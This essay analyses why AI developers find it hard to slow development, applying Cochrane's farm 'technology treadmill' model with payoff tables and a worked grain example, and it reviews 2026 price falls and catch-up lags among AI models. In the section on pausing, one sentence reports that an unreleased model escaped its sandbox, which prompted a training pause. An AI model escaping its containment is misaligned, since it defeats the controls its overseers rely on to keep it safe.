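# Competitive treadmills and the difficulty of slowing AI development

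## What is a competitive treadmill?

A competitive treadmill is a market or rivalry in which each competitor must keep adopting new technology to avoid falling behind, so none can safely stop alone. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane introduced the image to describe farmers who kept buying better equipment while crop prices fell. In 2026 the leaders of rival AI companies began to describe their own business in much the same way, saying that development may have to slow down and that no company can slow it alone.

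In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. The blogger Mowshowitz reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown itself had to begin. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on AI, partly so that cautious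 companies would not fall behind (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capabilities are what a model can do, not how safely it does it. Developers raise capabilities partly by using more compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models. Compute comes from AI chips, which companies gather in the hundreds of thousands, as Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate's foreign relations committee. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download and run, so its maker cannot easily withdraw it. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

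### Three conditions

Suppose that *n* companies each decide whether to adopt a new technology. Let A(k) be the profit of a company that has adopted it when k companies in all have done so, and let H(k) be the profit of a company that is still holding back at that point. The rivalry is a treadmill if three things are true:

1. Adopting pays whatever the others do: A(k + 1) is greater than H(k) for every k from 0 to n − 1.
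2. Each adoption lowers what the non-adopters earn: H(k) falls as k rises.
3. The gains from adopting fade as others follow: A(k) falls as k rises.

The situation changes if any of these conditions is missing. If adopting a technology were profitable only while few others had adopted it, some companies could sensibly go without it. If adoption by rivals did not harm the holdouts, a company that stood still would miss an opportunity but keep what it had. If early adopters kept their extra profit for good, they would have little need to hurry on to the next technology. In a treadmill, that extra profit, called the innovator's profit, lasts only until rivals catch up and prices fall, so a company that wants it back has to adopt each new improvement. For an AI developer, adopting usually means training and releasing a more capable model.

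The conditions don't determine whether the companies end up worse off. That depends on whether A(n), which each company earns once all have adopted, is higher or lower than H(0), which each earned before any did. If A(n) is higher, the whole industry has gained. If it is lower, every company would have earned more had they all held back, even though adopting was the more profitable choice for each. With two companies, this second case is a prisoner's dilemma. The profits in the table are illustrative.

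| | Firm 2 holds back | Firm 2 adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 holds back** | Firm 1 earns 3, Firm 2 earns 3 | Firm 1 earns 1, Firm 2 earns 5 |
| **Firm 1 adopts** | Firm 1 earns 5, Firm 2 earns 1 | Firm 1 earns 2, Firm 2 earns 2 |

If Firm 2 holds back, Firm 1 earns 5 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If Firm 2 adopts, Firm 1 earns 2 by adopting and 1 by holding back. Firm 1 therefore adopts either way. Firm 2 faces the same payoffs and also adopts, so both earn 2 when they could have earned 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because either firm can raise its profit from 3 to 5 by breaking it. The table also meets the other treadmill conditions, because a holdout's profit drops from 3 to 1 when its rival adopts, and an adopter's drops from 5 to 2 when its rival follows.

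In the AI version, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. These payoffs fall on different people. Commercial defeat hurts the company, while a serious AI accident would largely hurt people who have no stake in it. Counting only profit, the developers might all be better off for having adopted, because all their sales would grow while the public carried the risk. So whether the developers face a dilemma depends on how heavily they weigh that risk. Their statements in 2026 are some evidence that a number of them weigh it heavily. The table also leaves out customers, who often gain from a treadmill because the profit the innovator loses reaches them as lower prices.

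### What slowing alone costs

A prisoner's dilemma is one kind of collective action problem, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) defines as a situation in which all parties would be better off if they could cooperate, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. That belief can rest on a mistake about rivals. A developer that overestimates how much it would lose by slowing down will behave as though it were on a treadmill, and better information might be enough for it to slow down.

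Some developers have now slowed down despite the competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for running models safely. Altman and Brockman later wrote that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost," according to Constantin. Anthropic then put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called this delay very substantial because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is half that gap. Amodei added that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage posted to the forum LessWrong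 in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

These episodes show that a company can slow down alone for weeks at a time. Under the treadmill model, a company loses its place if it stays stopped, and a pause of a few weeks is a weak test of that. The accounts of what companies lost by pausing also come from executives, who have a reason to make the losses look large.

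A competitive treadmill exists only if holding back hurts the company that does it. Whether one company's pause would slow AI development overall is a separate question. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic argued in a June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems) that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. In a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Anthropic added that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. This argument is about the world's rate of progress, and a company could accept it and still be able to pause without hurting itself.

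### Races, lock-in and preference

Writers on AI tend to call every kind of competitive pressure a race. For example, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing to win market share and attract investors' cash, which is close to a treadmill in the sense above. A race in the strict sense ends at a finish line, and whoever arrives first keeps the prize, so the gains do not fade when others follow.

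OpenAI's charter assumes a finish line of this kind. In it, the company promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The same idea appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026) insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause while the United States seeks a deal with China. If the talks fail, Lifland would have development resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China." Recursive self-improvement could turn a treadmill into a race. If better models speed up the building of still better ones, a small lead might grow by itself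 until nobody could close it.

Races and treadmills should produce different behavior. In a race, a runner with a long lead can ease off and still win, and one hopelessly far behind may give up. On a treadmill, the leader's advantage erodes as soon as rivals copy it, and laggards keep adopting new technology to survive. Evidence for one or the other would therefore come from how long leads last and whether companies that fall behind recover. Chhabra said that Chinese developers were staying close behind American ones partly through distillation, the training of smaller models to mimic larger ones, as one would expect if gains fade. If leads began to widen as AI took over more of the research, a race would become the better description.

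The difference matters for policy. On a treadmill, a limit that applies to everyone can do some good even if companies sometimes break it, since a company that cheats a little earns only a temporary profit. In a race, one hidden breach could decide the outcome, so the parties would need much stronger ways to verify that the others are keeping the agreement, or an arrangement for sharing the prize, as in OpenAI's charter.

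With lock-in, the pressure comes from a company's own past commitments. Switching away from a technology or plan costs more than any single party will bear, perhaps because of long contracts, debts, half-finished buildings or promises to investors. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term for a different problem, the danger that AI will fix today's values in place permanently.) The sums in AI are large enough to raise the possibility of lock-in. Axios called the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and linked roughly 40% of the stock market to it. One way to distinguish lock-in from a treadmill is to ask what a company would do if all its rivals verifiably stopped. A company on a treadmill could stop too, but a locked-in company would carry on because it would still have bills to pay. The best evidence of lock-in is therefore a company's contracts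 and the penalties for leaving them. An agreement among rivals to slow down would not remove those obligations, so the remedy is to make leaving cheaper, for example through renegotiated contracts or public compensation.

Finally, a developer may want to go fast. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised competition for driving progress and giving people choice. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Coordination might remove the outside obstacles that make a pause infeasible, but a company that considers a pause undesirable would decline to pause even without them.

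One objection to the July statement, listed in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, made the same complaint about Altman by sarcastically wishing there were someone who could do something about the problem. The joke is partly fair, but it assumes that a company that can stop its own work can also stop the work of others.

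Preference and pressure are hard to separate, partly because what one company prefers to do puts pressure on the next. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the complaint that by racing toward more powerful AI, Anthropic leads others to race as well. Amodei's defense is what he calls the "Race to the Top," in which companies compete on safety. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those employers become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, this is itself a small treadmill, in which companies must adopt safety practices to keep up. But he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

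Public statements cannot settle how much a company's speed comes from its own preference, since a company that likes speed has every reason to blame its rivals for it. Conduct is better evidence, especially when restraint would sacrifice little. Useful evidence includes what a developer does with a comfortable lead, whether it matches a rival's pause, and whether it supports binding rules with penalties. Where preference is the main cause, coordination among the companies will slow them less than hoped, and slowing them down would take laws or liability that make speed less rewarding.

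All four explanations can apply to one company at the same time. A developer might lose its innovator's profit to imitators, hope for a decisive lead, owe money on data centers, and sincerely believe in the benefits of faster progress. It remains unclear how much of frontier AI's pace comes from a treadmill and what could stop one.

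## How does the technology treadmill work in farming?

Willard Cochrane described the treadmill in his 1958 book, *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality*, to explain why American farmers were not growing richer as they became more productive. Farm income per person was about the same in 1957 as in 1948, while incomes in the rest of the economy had kept rising. Cochrane dismissed as a myth the common view that farm prices and incomes would recover on their own if the government left agriculture alone or helped it through one bad patch. Cavin (1958), reviewing the book, summarized its basic tenet as a persistent tendency for new technology to make farm supply outrun demand. President Kennedy read the book and chose Cochrane as his chief agricultural economist because of it, as Levins (2001) recounts in *An Essay on Farm Income*.

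### From early adoption to exit

The process starts when a few farmers adopt a new machine, seed or chemical that lowers the cost of each bushel. They add too little to the total harvest to lower the market price, so they make more profit on each bushel. Cochrane called this kind of farmer "Mr. Early Bird."

Other farmers then copy the method, slowly at first and then quickly, until everyone who can use it does. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of agricultural knowledge and technology, gives hybrid maize in Iowa as the classic case. Most new methods also raise yields, so the total harvest grows. But well-fed people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so the price has to fall a long way before buyers will take the extra grain.

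The lower price wipes out the innovator's profit and also cuts the income of farmers who changed nothing. The average farmer now adopts the method just to maintain the same income. Some never manage to, perhaps because they are too poor, too old or too ill. They eventually give up farming, and early adopters often take over their land. When the next technology arrives, the process repeats with fewer, larger farms.

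A farmer who foresees this still has no reason to hold back. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) explains that each farmer takes the price as given, so any method that lowers costs or raises yields will raise that farmer's return. A farmer who refused it would give up that gain without protecting the price, which depends on what thousands of other farms do.

Low returns drive people and land out of farming only slowly, so prices are slow to recover. The usual explanation, given in Hansen (2019), *The agricultural treadmill*, is that many farm assets are worth little in any other industry, so they stay in use even when they earn poorly. Entry is also fairly easy, so any line of farming that becomes profitable soon attracts more producers. Between 1980 and 2002, the inflation-adjusted prices of major US crops fell by more than 60%, while the cropland in use shrank by only about 6%, according to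 *Commodity Prices Vary More than U.S. Cropland Acreage*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. These figures fit the explanation, but farm programs also changed over the same years and may account for part of the stability in acreage.

### A worked example

Suppose a farm sells 1,000 units of grain at $5 each. Each unit costs $4 to produce, so the farm makes a profit of $1,000. A new method cuts the unit cost to $3.40 and raises output by 4%. The first farm to adopt it sells 1,040 units at a margin of $1.60 and makes $1,664.

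The effect on price and profit depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −0.25, a 1% price cut raises purchases by 0.25%, so farmers must cut the price by about 16% to sell 4% more grain. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, as it is here. If the elasticity is −2, demand is elastic, and a price cut of about 2% is enough. The table shows the price and one farm's yearly profit as the method spreads through an industry of identical farms.

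| Farms using the new method | Price, elasticity −0.25 | Adopter earns | Holdout earns | Price, elasticity −2 | Adopter earns | Holdout earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $5.00 | $1,664 | $1,000 | $5.00 | $1,664 | $1,000 |
| Half | $4.60 | $1,248 | $600 | $4.95 | $1,612 | $950 |
| Nearly all | $4.20 | $832 | $200 | $4.90 | $1,560 | $900 |

Adopters earn more than holdouts in every row. At a price of *p*, the difference between them is

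1,040(*p* − 3.40) − 1,000(*p* − 4) = 40*p* + 464.

The 40*p* is the farm's revenue from its 40 extra units, and the $464 is the fall in its total cost, from $4,000 to $3,536. Both are positive at any price, so adopting raises the farm's profit regardless of demand or what the other farms do. Both sides of the table therefore meet the three conditions for a treadmill.

Whether adopters end up better off than before anyone adopted depends on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of −0.25, a farm's revenue falls from $5,000 to $4,368. That loss of $632 is more than the $464 saved on costs, so its profit drops from $1,000 to $832. With an elasticity of −2, revenue rises slightly, to $5,096, and the farm keeps the cost saving as well. Inelastic demand reduces revenue, but in this example the loss exceeds the cost saving only if the elasticity is closer to zero than about −0.31. At −0.5,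 the price would settle at $4.60 and every adopter would earn $1,248, more than at the start. Cochrane's pessimism about farm incomes therefore depends on a strong claim about demand, which Cavin's review reports as "extremely inelastic."

A second round shows why farms disappear. Suppose another invention cuts unit costs by 15% and raises output by 4%, and the price again falls by 16%, to about $3.53. Farms that adopt both inventions now earn about $690 a year. A farm that stopped after the first earns about $133, and one that adopted neither loses $472.

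The example also casts doubt on the common claim that falling prices make farmers innovate faster. Adopting the first method is worth $664 a year when the price is $5 and $632 when it is $4.20. The lower price slightly reduces the payoff but increases the need to adopt, because a farmer who holds out and earns only $200 may not be able to carry on. Harvey (1991), in *Beneficiaries in the human food chain*, accepts that a squeeze may speed up adoption but expects the cost and risk of new methods to limit the effect. A farmer with no savings and a poor harvest, for example, may badly need a new tractor but be unable to buy one. Output did rise in Britain while real prices fell, but Harvey warns against inferring that the falling prices caused the extra output.

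Elasticity also depends on how widely the technology spreads. A small country that trades freely sells at the world price, which its own harvest barely affects. Its farmers can all adopt a new method and keep the gains until farmers abroad adopt it too. Harvey's history of British farming gives an example. Farmers did well between 1850 and 1875, when better methods coincided with growing demand from industrial towns. Then the new methods spread overseas, and railways and steamships brought cheap imports. From 1875 to the end of the century, wheat prices fell by half and livestock prices by a quarter. Imitation was not the only cause, since cheaper transport and newly farmed land had much to do with the fall. But the innovators' profits had lasted for decades, much longer than a simple account of the treadmill would suggest.

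### Who keeps the gains

In Cochrane's original account, consumers received the gains as cheaper food. In the example, with an elasticity of −0.25, the buyers of one farm's grain gain about $816 a year from the lower price, while the farm loses $168. With an elasticity of −2, the buyers gain only about $102 and the farm gains $560. The total gain is about $650 in both cases because it comes mainly from the cheaper method. Elasticity mostly affects how farmers and buyers share it. A treadmill can therefore be good for society even if it disappoints every producer, and an agreement among farmers to refuse the method could leave them better off and the public worse off.

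That conclusion leaves out harm to people outside the market. Harvey lists nitrates in groundwater, chemical residues in food and the loss of hedgerows, none of which appear in the price of grain. Weltagrarbericht adds that the treadmill gives farmers a reason to push such costs onto others. A farmer who pays to avoid pollution has higher costs than neighbors who do not, but must sell at the same price.

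Governments often acted to keep farm prices from falling, and Cochrane came to think that this sent the gains to landowners. *Farm Land Prices and Farm Technological Advance* (Herdt and Cochrane, 1966) described how farmers who expect higher incomes from new technology and price supports bid up the price of land. Levins and Cochrane returned to the idea in their 1996 article "The Treadmill Revisited." As Hansen summarizes it, public support softened the fall in prices, but its value passed into land prices, which raised farmers' costs and reduced their earnings again.

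Suppose the government in the worked example keeps the price at $5 by buying the surplus grain. Every adopter now earns $1,664 instead of $832. But a tenant who would accept $1,000 can offer up to $664 more in rent, and so can every rival tenant. Levins gives a similar example in which an acre of corn brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow, leaving $100 for the farmer and the landlord to divide. Farmers bid the rent up from $10 until the one willing to work for the least offers $80 and keeps $20. A higher corn price would restart the bidding at a higher level. A farmer who owns the land keeps the whole $100, so price supports can enrich landowners without helping tenants.

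Some of the evidence supports this. According to Levins, US net farm income less than tripled between 1951 and 1997, while the income of landlords who did not farm rose tenfold. This comparison probably overstates the shift, because non-farmers also came to own more of the land. Per-acre figures avoid that problem. On corn land in southwestern Minnesota, the farmer's profit per acre never exceeded the landlord's rent from 1983 to 1997, though this is only one crop in one region. In Britain, Harvey found that land prices, machinery costs and capital costs had risen almost as fast as productivity, and that what farmers had left over changed little. Offutt and Shoemaker (1990) similarly concluded in *Agricultural Land, Technology And Farm Policy* that the benefits of US limits on planted acreage passed to landowners through higher land values. Under a quota on sales, the gains go to whoever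 holds the quota.

Landowners capture the gains because nobody can make more land and farmers compete to use it. Suppliers of other inputs can also capture gains if there are few of them. Harvey points out that fertilizer and chemical makers are few enough to set their own prices, unlike wheat farmers, and so could keep some of the benefit of a new product. Levins goes further, arguing that agribusiness companies develop and promote new technology for their own profit and that patented seeds could one day be worth more than the land. He cites an economist's Senate testimony that food manufacturers and retail chains earned more than 17% on equity in the 1990s, compared with 2.39% for farms. The farm figure counts only current income, so it presumably misses the rise in land values that Levins describes. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about farmers who own land than about tenants.

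Skill is also scarce, but farmers can use it elsewhere. In *The Process of an Innovation Cycle*, Kislev and Shchori-Bachrach (1973) developed a theory in which skilled and experimenting producers adopt an innovation first and less skilled ones follow. If the extra supply lowers the price enough, the profit vanishes, and the skilled producers may be the ones to leave because they can earn more in other work. In the worked example, a skilled farmer who could earn $1,000 in another line would quit once adopters earned only $832, while a less skilled farmer whose best alternative paid $500 would stay. Cochrane's account implies that laggards will fail and early adopters will take over their land. In the innovation cycle, the early adopters may have moved on to another crop or business by the time the innovation is common. Both can happen in the same industry, so counting the farmers who leave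 can overstate the treadmill's harm, since some may have left for better-paid work.

### The American record

The number of US farms peaked at 6.8 million in 1935 and fell sharply until the early 1970s, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. The decline has been much slower since 1982. Feed & Grain reported 1,865,000 farms in 2025 (*The number of US farms declines slightly in 2025*), nearly three quarters fewer than at the peak. The average farm covered 469 acres, not much more than the 440 acres of the early 1970s.

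That average hides most of the consolidation because the count includes many tiny farms. DTN's *US Farm Numbers Drop 8% Since 2018* (2026) noted that about 48% of US farms sell less than $10,000 worth of produce a year, and many of these are probably hobbies or part-time operations. Farms with sales under $100,000 make up 78.8% of the total but hold only 25.7% of the farmland. In 2025 the number of farms fell in nearly every sales class but grew among those selling $1 million or more, as we would expect from the treadmill. Many small farms survive because their owners do not depend on them for a living.

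The timing of the decline in farm numbers fits Cochrane's account fairly well. Clarke, in *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*, reports few gains in farm productivity in the three decades before 1930. From 1935 through the 1970s, output per unit of all inputs grew by 3% a year and output per worker by 4.6%. But the USDA Economic Research Service attributes the decline to the growth of jobs outside farming as well as to new technology. Farm numbers peaked in the middle of the Depression, when farm incomes were disastrously low but there was little work in the cities, which suggests that low prices alone did not drive people out of farming. The count of lost farms also includes families who left for better-paid factory jobs and may have gained from the move.

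Crop prices fit the treadmill theory for most of the twentieth century, but then stopped fitting it. *Inflation-adjusted price indices for corn, wheat, and soybeans show long-term declines* (Ates, 2024) attributes the general fall in real crop prices over the past century to rising productivity. But farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, finds that the decline ended around 1990 and that real prices showed no trend over the next 30 years. It links the change to a tighter balance between world supply and demand. Carolan, a critic cited by Hansen, had objected that the theory assumes limited growth in consumption, even though biofuels and livestock use more and more crops. If demand grows as fast as productivity, farmers can keep adopting new methods without driving prices down. They still face pressure to keep up, because farms that don't adopt the methods have higher costs, but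 adoption no longer has to make everyone poorer.

Farm income is harder to interpret. US farm output almost doubled between 1960 and 1998, and Levins says that farmers as a group got little of the growth in the value of what they sold. But because there were fewer farmers, income per farmer could still rise even if the total stayed flat. From 1935 to 1957, while the number of farms was falling quickly, farm income per person grew at least as fast as income elsewhere, although nearly all of that growth came before 1949. Today the typical farm household is not poor by national standards, but much of its income usually comes from work off the farm. USDA Economic Research Service's *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2025) has separate categories for farms whose operators have retired and for those whose operators mainly do other work. A schoolteacher who keeps twenty cows, for example,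 can raise the income figures for farm households even if the cows earn nothing. A better test would track full-time farmers and count the rise in the value of their land as well as their yearly profit.

Many of the surviving farmers prospered. In the worked example, a farmer who adopts the technology and then takes over a neighbor's equally large farm earns $832 on each farm, or $1,664 in total, before paying for the neighbor's land. The first adopter made the same amount. Farming can therefore become less profitable per acre while the remaining farmers grow richer, as long as they keep expanding. Growth also brings debt. IATP, an advocacy group critical of agribusiness, points to farmers who followed the advice to "get big" and later filed for bankruptcy. Farm bankruptcies were rising again in 2025, according to an American Farm Bureau Federation analysis cited in Farm Policy News' *Number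 of U.S. Farms Shrank by 15,000 in 2025* (2026). Farms that stayed small also closed in large numbers, so these cases do not show that growing was a worse choice than staying small.

### How much of the treadmill was policy?

Cochrane's steps begin with a new technology and do not cover where it comes from. Much of it came from governments. Harvey's explanation is that competition passes the benefits of better farming to consumers, who get the lower price whether or not they helped pay for the research. Early adopters would pay something for new methods, but much less than the methods are worth to everyone, so the state has to fund the rest. This argument is strongest for knowledge that anyone can copy, such as a better crop rotation. It is weaker for a patented seed, because the company that owns the patent can charge for it, and much of the technology that worries Levins is of that kind.

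Governments had good reasons to fund agricultural research. Weltagrarbericht describes the treadmill as a deliberate policy in which public laboratories develop new methods and competition among farmers spreads them at no further cost. The returns on research were high, food became cheaper, and farming released workers for other industries. Farmers rarely complained, partly because their union leaders tended to be early adopters who profited from the process. *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth* credits public and private research with helping to raise US farm productivity 3.5-fold between 1910 and 2007, but warns that cause and effect are hard to separate. If research spending did much to set the pace, a government could have slowed the treadmill by funding less research, though food would then have cost consumers more.

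A subsidy that guarantees a price protects farmers who do not adopt new technology from falling prices, but it also increases the reward for raising yields, because each extra bushel is worth more. In the worked example, the gain from adopting is $664 at a guaranteed price of $5 and $632 at the market price of $4.20. The difference is small because the method in the example mainly cuts costs. It would be larger for a method that mainly raises output. The guarantee also makes it less risky for a farmer to borrow for a new machine, because a price collapse is less likely to reduce the farmer's income. Adoption under a support program is weak evidence of a treadmill, because farmers could be responding to the subsidy.

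Policy also affected who could keep up. The share of US farm operators who were Black fell from 14% in 1920 to 4% in 1969. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) traces part of the decline to discrimination in land, education and credit policy. A farmer who can't get a loan may understand a new technology and still be unable to adopt it. Cochrane's model treats late adoption as a matter of timing and doesn't explain why some farmers are always late to adopt.

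Some farmers have tried to escape the treadmill by selling organic food, which looked promising because demand for it was growing faster than for ordinary food and buyers seemed less sensitive to its price. Hansen found that milk yields and farm sizes followed almost the same path on organic and conventional farms in Denmark. From 2000 to 2019, farmers' selling prices for milk and eggs fell in both sectors even before adjusting for inflation. Conventional farmers can convert within a few years if organic farming pays better, and one farm's organic milk is much like another's. Organic farmers may still have earned more than conventional ones, since a falling price can still include a premium. But these trends suggest that a premium product offers little protection from the treadmill when other producers can learn to make it.

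## Do falling prices and fast imitation trap AI developers in the same way?

Falling prices and fast imitation only partly trap AI developers the way they trap farmers. An AI developer that stands still loses ground far faster than a farmer does, because the price of any given capability collapses within months and rivals soon match each new model. But in Cochrane's model, keeping up shrinks a farmer's income, and it has not shrunk Anthropic's. The accounts Anthropic published in late 2026, in preparation for selling shares to the public, show that its revenue rose while prices fell.

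### How fast the price of a capability falls

AI models change from year to year in a way that a bushel of wheat does not, so researchers track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard test). Roodman and Bye (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Real US crop prices took 22 years to fall by about 60%, while at Epoch's rate the cost of an AI capability falls that far in little more than four months.

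Prices fall fastest for new capabilities. Soon after a model first reaches a given score, the cost of reaching it falls by 66% a quarter. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology push the price down. If they are right, the premium is an innovator's profit that lasts for months instead of years.

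Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of math problems and only a 3.2-fold fall on another. Even at the slowest of these rates, a capability would cost less than a third as much after a year.

Benchmark costs may exaggerate the pressure on a seller, because a customer who wants finished work also pays for failed attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result. One reader made this point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article and expected these extra costs to fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the decline came from investors subsidizing users. Subsidies can explain some of it, but probably not much, because a company that starts covering half its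 costs with investors' money can halve its price only once, which cannot produce a 13-fold fall year after year.

The table shows how these rates would affect a developer that kept selling the same model and had to match the price of the cheapest equivalent. If prices fall 13-fold each year, the share of the original price left after *t* months is 13^(−*t*/12).

| Fall per quarter | Left after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
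|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (average) | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 66% (newly reached scores) | 34% | 12% | 1% |
| 32% (scores first reached two years earlier) | 68% | 46% | 21% |

The middle row overstates the loss over a full year, because the decline slows as a capability ages. By the same calculation, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November corresponds to a fall of about 26% at the average rate, or 39% for a new capability.

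A developer that pauses training can still make its current models cheaper to run with better software and newer chips. Chips alone would not let it match falling prices. Roodman and Bye found that the price of compute falls only a sixth as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Much of the rest of that fall in cost probably comes from small models that can now do what only large ones could before. How much a pause hurts a developer therefore depends on what it covers. A company that stopped training models of every size would soon have to sell at a loss or lose customers, but one that held back only its most capable models could keep cutting the price of its less capable ones.

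### How quickly rivals catch up

Among companies that keep their models' parameters private, a lead in 2026 could disappear within weeks. *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Anthropic's month-old Claude Fable 5 on an index of general ability, at about a third of the cost. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and by September 9 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied it at roughly 40% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

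Eight days is too short to copy a frontier model, so OpenAI must have been building Astra for months, in parallel with Anthropic's work. This ends Anthropic's premium just as copying would, since a premium lasts only until an equivalent product goes on sale. But secrecy offers little protection against a rival that develops an equivalent model independently.

OpenAI also undercut its own Astra, for which it charged 2.5 times as much as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reported that by the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. In November, ten weeks after Astra's launch, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At Epoch's average rate of decline, the cost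 would have fallen only to about 62% of Astra's in that time.

A wheat farmer never faces this choice, because one farm's harvest does not move the price. But a company with a large market share loses sales of its old product when it launches a cheaper one, so it has a reason to wait. OpenAI's haste suggests that it expected to lose those sales to rivals anyway, as a company on a treadmill would. Chips were scarce in 2026, so OpenAI may also have wanted a model that needed less computing for each task in order to serve more customers with the chips it had.

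Open-weight models match the scores of closed models a few months later. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between each open-weight release and the first closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, was 175 days behind at its release. Earlier lags were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so there has been no clear trend since 2024. This looks more like a treadmill than a race, because closed models have kept their lead without extending it.

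Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October to use mostly private data, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12, though the new index also tested different skills, which may account for part of the change. A closed developer may therefore have more time before open models catch up than Raschka's dates suggest, at least with customers whose work does not resemble a public test.

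Once a developer has released a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, and competition among those sellers pushes the price toward the cost of running it. That price is the closest thing in AI to the market price of wheat. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because those companies' own models also keep getting cheaper at every level of performance. His argument depends on the leaders continuing to release new models. Mozilla, a longtime advocate of open software, makes the same assumption in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which describes a gap between open and closed models that "resets every release cycle." The gap would stop resetting if the closed developers stopped releasing models.

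### Distillation

Distillation is one way to catch up. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. This is cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error, although the developer still needs a capable model to start from and the compute to train it. Companies also distill their own large models into smaller ones, which may help explain why cheap models appear so soon after expensive ones.

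Followers can use a leader's model to train their own, a practice called distillation. This shortens the life of the leader's profit, but it also gives the leader some control over the pace. Followers can distill a model only once they have access to it, so the leader can slow them by blocking suspicious accounts or delaying release. If followers depended entirely on distillation, they would catch up with a leader that paused and then have no more advanced model to learn from. The leader would lose its advantage but would not fall far behind.

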